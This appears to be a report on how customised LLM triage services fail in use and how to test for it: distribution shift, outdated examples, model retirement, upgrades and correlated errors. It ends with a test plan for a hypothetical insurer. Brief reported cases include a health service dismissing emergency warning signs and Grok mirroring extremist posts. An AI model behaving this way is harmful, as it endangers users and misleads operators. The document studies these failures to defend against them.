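Some evidence from real robots is encouraging. Xu and colleagues report that their model also followed unfamiliar instructions better than existing methods in real-world experiments. Xie and Alanwar cite V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on more than a million hours of video and then trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories without further training there, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time depending on the object. This shows that a robot can work in a new place. However, V-JEPA 2 was trained very differently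 from a model fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, and the experiment did not test for the shortcuts found in LIBERO.

People who record demonstrations on a real arm can move the objects and the camera between recordings and demonstrate several instructions in the same scene, though they usually cannot generate a thousand rearranged copies of each task and check that they work. The contrast between the Goal and Object suites suggests that demonstrating several instructions in one scene is especially useful, because the robot then has to use the words to know what to do.

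## How do customised services fail in use, and which tests would show it first?

A customised service can make errors that go unnoticed for weeks while its overall accuracy looks fine. If the insurer's model labels an emergency ROUTINE, the message goes in with the refund requests, and staff may not find out until the customer's family calls. A robot reaching for the wrong can is easier to catch because anyone watching sees the mistake.

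Evidence from services in daily use is scarce. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found no study that evaluated a model's output within clinical workflows. More often, researchers test a model retrospectively on real messages or records. This is closer to actual use than a benchmark, but it doesn't show what staff and customers do with the answers.

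### The app brings in typed emergencies

The insurer's launch goes well because nearly all emergencies arrive by phone, but the phone rule starts to fail when the app opens a new channel. Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar change in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*. Their models are used to estimate, from messages written by people with HIV, how likely each person is to miss their medication. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 11,700 sentences, mostly from a health chatbot and interviews, and tested them on 1,000 sentences from online forums and a community organisation's question page. The selected model's macro-F1 was 0.79 on held-out sentences from the original sources and 0.57 on the new ones.

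A simpler measure looks more reassuring. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed any risk at all, its F1 score for risky sentences slipped from 0.89 to 0.86. But 71% of the new sentences contained a risk, compared with 45% of the original test sentences. A program that flagged every new sentence would find all the risks (a recall of 1), and 70.6% of its flags would be right (a precision of 0.706). Its score would be

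F1 = 2 × 0.706 × 1 / (0.706 + 1) ≈ 0.83.

The same program would have scored only 0.62 on the original test sentences. The model was far better than this crude program on familiar sources but barely better on new ones.

Ma and colleagues found a shortcut-like error among the original test sentences, where the model put sentences containing "holiday" under daily habits even when the patient meant a drug holiday, a break from the medication. They did not establish that a shortcut caused the loss. The new sentences also had a different mix of risk levels, and most were translations from French.

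Customised services have had mixed results when moved to a second hospital. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* describes a system that looks for unexpected findings in scan reports. The system's F1 score fell from 0.925 to 0.812 at a second hospital, although the scoring method understated its real performance in both cases. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, fine-tuned models lost between 2.5% and 19.75% of their scores on Spanish records from a second hospital, and larger models generally lost less.

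Other systems lost almost nothing. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, a small Qwen model with three examples in its prompt scored 0.984 on the original records and 0.968 on external ones. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors* sorted the reasons for prescriptions slightly better at a new hospital (0.97) than at the original ones (0.95), but its lowest score for any category fell from 0.77 to 0.70. The insurer cannot tell from these figures how its own service will fare, so it needs to test the model on typed emergencies before the app goes live.

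### An emergency that looks like a baggage claim

A customer writes: "The airline lost my suitcase with my insulin in it. I'm very thirsty and I keep being sick. How do I claim?" Most of the message resembles a routine claim, but the symptoms could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on cases of this kind. Nothing suggests that OpenAI adapted the service with a handful of examples, but its task is close to the insurer's. Doctors wrote 60 short case descriptions, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies with one clearly correct answer, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It made no such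 error in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

The 33 errors came from 64 responses covering only two conditions, so they do not show that the service misses half of all emergencies. The service underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The researchers also made it choose one of four levels of urgency, while a real user might receive more qualified advice. Even so, these results contrast sharply with those for the textbook cases. When explaining its ratings of the asthma case, the service sometimes mentioned a warning sign of failing breathing and then dismissed it.

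*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reduced the randomness in a model's word choice to make its answers more reproducible, but the model still underrated urgent symptoms in invented Japanese cases. Asking the same question again would not reliably expose this kind of error.

Overall scores are also poor at exposing rare errors. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that models generally transferred well between groups of patients, but a Llama model found every mention of suicidal thoughts in one group's notes and only 80% in another's. If one in a thousand of the insurer's messages is an emergency that looks like a claim, missing every such emergency lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

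### The rule changes but the examples stay

In its second year, the insurer decides to count lost medication as urgent, but five demonstrations in its prompt still label messages about lost tablets ROUTINE.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this kind of change concept drift, because the right answer to the same input has changed. The launch of the app caused data drift, another name for distribution shift. Collecting app messages helps with data drift, but with concept drift the insurer also has to find and correct its old labels.

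Adding new examples without deleting the old ones is inefficient. Suppose, as before, that each label is nine times more likely under the rule that produced it than under the other. The five outdated examples then multiply the odds against the new rule by 9⁵, or about 59,000. The insurer would need five new examples to cancel them, but could get the same effect immediately by deleting the old ones from the prompt. If the insurer has fine-tuned the model, deleting the examples has no effect until it retrains the model.

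The insurer's test set can go out of date too. If it still contains the old labels, the outdated model will pass and a corrected one will fail.

There seem to be no field studies of services whose demonstrations have become wrong, so the evidence is indirect. *Risk-based test framework* cites studies in which drift made clinical prediction models significantly worse when nobody recalibrated them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which deals with questions about changing laws, cites work by Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models did worse on text the longer after their training period it was written.

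### The provider retires the model

The insurer can choose when to change its rule, but not when its provider retires the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It scheduled several older models to shut down on October 23, 2026, including fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

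The best field evidence on any of these failures concerns model retirements. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code changes on GitHub that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. In the full set of 3,933 matched changes, the median change came 39 days after shutdown. Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came late, compared with about one in seven for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice.

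A late migration does not always mean the service broke. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late migrations repaired a failure, while 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no breakage. The projects were open source and some may have had no active users, so companies with paying customers may migrate sooner, although popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones.

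In about 8% of the genuine migrations in the sample, the application had hidden the error. One application, which identified dog breeds, had been answering "Golden Retriever" every time. The insurer's software could hide errors in a similar way if a programmer made ROUTINE the default label whenever the model fails to respond. Every emergency would then go into the slow queue with no error message.

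Replacing a fine-tuned model takes the most work. The median migration added 693 lines of code for fine-tuned applications and 6 for those that used only prompts, though Kim found just 62 fine-tuned applications and a hand-checked subset gave lower figures. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken something that worked before.

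### The same prompt on a newer model

Moving a service to a new model can change its answers, even when the move is made on time. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the same two prompts on successive versions of several models. The models graded how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with people's.

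With a prompt that asked for the grade directly, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the share of grades that matched people's from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a prompt that broke the judgement into a set of questions, the same upgrade raised the share on the first dataset from 39.0% to 45.1%. After a minor update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the direct prompt's grade went from right to wrong in only 2.3% of cases.

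For the GPT upgrade, that figure was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. The older model got about 58% of grades right, so losing 28% of those would have lowered accuracy by at most about 16 percentage points, but accuracy fell by about 21. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong.

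An upgrade can also improve the average while making some answers worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items, with 50 attempts per item. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following detailed instructions rose by 1.9 points, but while 11.3% of the items reliably improved, 8.3% reliably got worse.

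The score on the same test fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking program allowed small differences in format. But a correct label in the wrong format, such as "Urgent.", might be as useless to the insurer's software as a wrong label.

Neither of these studies used a few-shot service. Yu and colleagues' prompts contained no demonstrations, and Xu and Wu used benchmarks. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) did test prompts with examples. Coteach, an education product, classified nine of 12 mathematics tasks correctly at first, six later, and nine again when the researchers added examples to the prompt. With only 12 tasks, a change of three could easily be chance.

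Companies regularly have to move their services to new models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a business whose providers have forced such a move roughly every 12 months. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration. A fixed set of tests and a written guide cut later migrations to a couple of weeks.

### Old messages become a pattern to follow

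The insurer then extends its service to whole conversations. The prompt now includes the customer's earlier messages, the labels the model gave them and retrieved replies to similar customers. The model should use this material as information but may imitate it instead.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a real case. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the bot and independent of the language model. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and that old code in it made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Dataconomy adds that, in xAI's account, the update caused Grok to mirror the tone and context of those posts.

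This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful text has the most effect when the prompt also gives a cue to continue it. But the explanation comes from the company, and outsiders would need the prompts and logs to check it, so the incident is a plausible but unconfirmed example of imitation. Musk also stressed a different fault, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. Grok may have both obeyed its users too readily and copied their posts, but these faults need different repairs.

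The other evidence comes from laboratories. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models acted as controllers in simulated dialogue. With one overly detailed prompt, a model that had replied only "Roger" became more likely to do so again. In one example, it replied "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover to another control centre. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the correct ones, it made the handover properly. With simpler prompts, the model's earlier replies did no harm.

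*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors researchers planted in a model's earlier turns, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, at least when they did not reason before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the prompts of 11 models. Performance on reasoning tasks fell by 10% to 20%, and the new mistakes resembled the old ones in structure. Even when a model successfully checked the failed attempts, this did not fully solve the problem.

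Four correctly labelled refund messages in a thread might therefore make the model more likely to label a fifth message ROUTINE, even if it reports chest pains. The insurer can reduce this risk by labelling each message in a fresh prompt without the earlier labels.

### Many services on one base model

Other insurers may build their services on the same base model. A customer whose wording one service mislabels could then get the same wrong label from the next. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still make society worse off.

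*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much models' errors overlap on forecasting questions. The correlation between errors averaged 0.679 for copies of the same model and 0.396 for different models. If N models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2.

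This matters if the insurer wants a second model as a safeguard. Suppose each model misses 5% of typed emergencies and the insurer treats a message as urgent if either model does. The chance that both miss the same message is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the models' misses. Independent models would both miss 0.25% of the emergencies. That rises to about 2.1% with a correlation of 0.396 and about 3.5% with 0.679. A second provider would still more than halve the misses, from 5% to about 2.1%, but would not come close to eliminating them. The figures could differ in practice because these correlations come from forecasts, not labels.

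Correlations between models' forecast errors can also exaggerate how much the models share weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who independently give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites stronger evidence of a shared weakness, from studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

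The clearest shared failures in the field are outages. In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, Kim counted 25 times as many repairs as in a typical week before the shutdown. Only about 8% of the migrations that named a new model moved to another provider, so most of these applications will also face the next model retirement together.

### A test plan for the insurer

OpenAI advises customers to set up evaluations before fine-tuning, and to rethink the task or prompt if 50 good examples make no difference. It gives advice on how many examples are needed to improve a model, but not on how many tests are needed to trust it. The insurer's tests should cover each failure separately.

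| Test | What the insurer prepares | Failure it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating cases | Emergencies and refund requests in every channel | A shortcut such as the phone rule |
| Several inputs per situation | Ten versions of each emergency, including misspelt ones, translations and reports by a relative | A rule that works on only some inputs |
| Unusual emergencies | Cases that doctors write to resemble ordinary claims | A confident error on a rare case |
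| Questions outside the task | Ordinary customer questions, some in the layout of the training data | Side effects and hidden triggers |
| Recent cases | New messages, labelled under the current rule | Outdated examples |
| Altered history | The same message after correct and incorrect earlier labels | Imitation of the conversation |
| Old and new model together | All of the above on both models | Damage from a model change |

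The insurer should report four results for the separating cases, one each for phoned emergencies, typed emergencies, phoned refund requests and typed refund requests. A model that follows the phone rule gets every case right in two of these groups and every case wrong in the other two, a pattern that a single average would hide. The insurer should count an emergency as passed only if the model labels all ten versions of it correctly.

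When a test fails, the natural fix is to add similar examples to the prompt or training data. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends collecting examples that target the remaining errors. But once a test message has been used as a demonstration, passing it is little evidence that the service can handle new messages, so the insurer needs to replace it with a new one.

The insurer should rerun the whole set after every change of model, prompt or retrieval system. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a model change as its own release, because providers sometimes update hosted models without fully listing what changed. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. It also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check, so the insurer can set up a warning months ahead.

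The insurer should run each test message several times. If an update lowers the chance of a correct label from 100% to 70%, a single run will miss the change 70% of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 3% of the time. The insurer should compare the results message by message, since the average can stay the same even when new errors appear. It should also keep the tests in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which some customers used for such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

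### What a clean result allows

Suppose that the model passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

The last column applies that rate to the 60 typed emergencies that the insurer receives each month after the app launches.

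| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still allowed | Missed emergencies a month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% | 13.3 |
| 20 | 14% | 8.3 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6 |

The row for 12 tests matches a result in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, where three models each labelled all 12 of the most urgent cases correctly. The researchers urge caution because the cases were few and fairly clear-cut. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

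These limits hold only for inputs like those tested. ChatGPT Health made no dangerous errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies. If those responses had been independent, the formula would have put the failure rate below 2.3% for such cases, but the failure rate on asthma and ketoacidosis was 52%.

The 128 responses were not independent, because they came from only four conditions. Similarly, 30 emergencies in ten versions each provide 300 messages but much less information than 300 unrelated emergencies would. A cautious insurer would use n = 30, which gives a limit of about 10% on the share of emergencies in which at least one version fails.

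A random sample of ordinary traffic would be a poor substitute for these tests. Before the app launched, the phone rule made five errors in every 1,000 messages, so a sample of 300 had about a 22% chance of containing no errors. From an error-free sample, the insurer could correctly conclude that the overall failure rate was below 1%, even though the model was missing every typed emergency.

Collecting 300 typed emergencies at the old rate of five a month would take five years, so staff and doctors would have to write most of them. These invented messages may be clearer than real ones. The insurer should therefore treat the 1% limit as provisional and replace the invented cases with real ones once the app is running.

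### Monitoring and referral

The insurer will still receive messages that nobody thought to test. It could refer those with low model confidence to staff, but a model that relies on a strong shortcut can assign high confidence to its errors. Referral should therefore also depend on features that ordinary software can check, such as a new channel, an unfamiliar language, an unusually long thread or a mention of symptoms in a message labelled ROUTINE. If the model fails to respond, the message should go to a person rather than receive a default label.

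Staff should also read a random sample of the messages that the model labels ROUTINE. After the app launches, a model that follows the phone rule would label 960 messages ROUTINE each month, and 60 of them would be emergencies. If staff read 50 of the 960, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one emergency.

If staff checked only a monthly sample, by the time they found one emergency it would be too late to act on most of the others. During the app's first weeks, staff should read every message sent through it, whatever its label. Their decisions would also give the insurer its first real collection of typed emergencies. It could use some as demonstrations and hold back the rest for testing.
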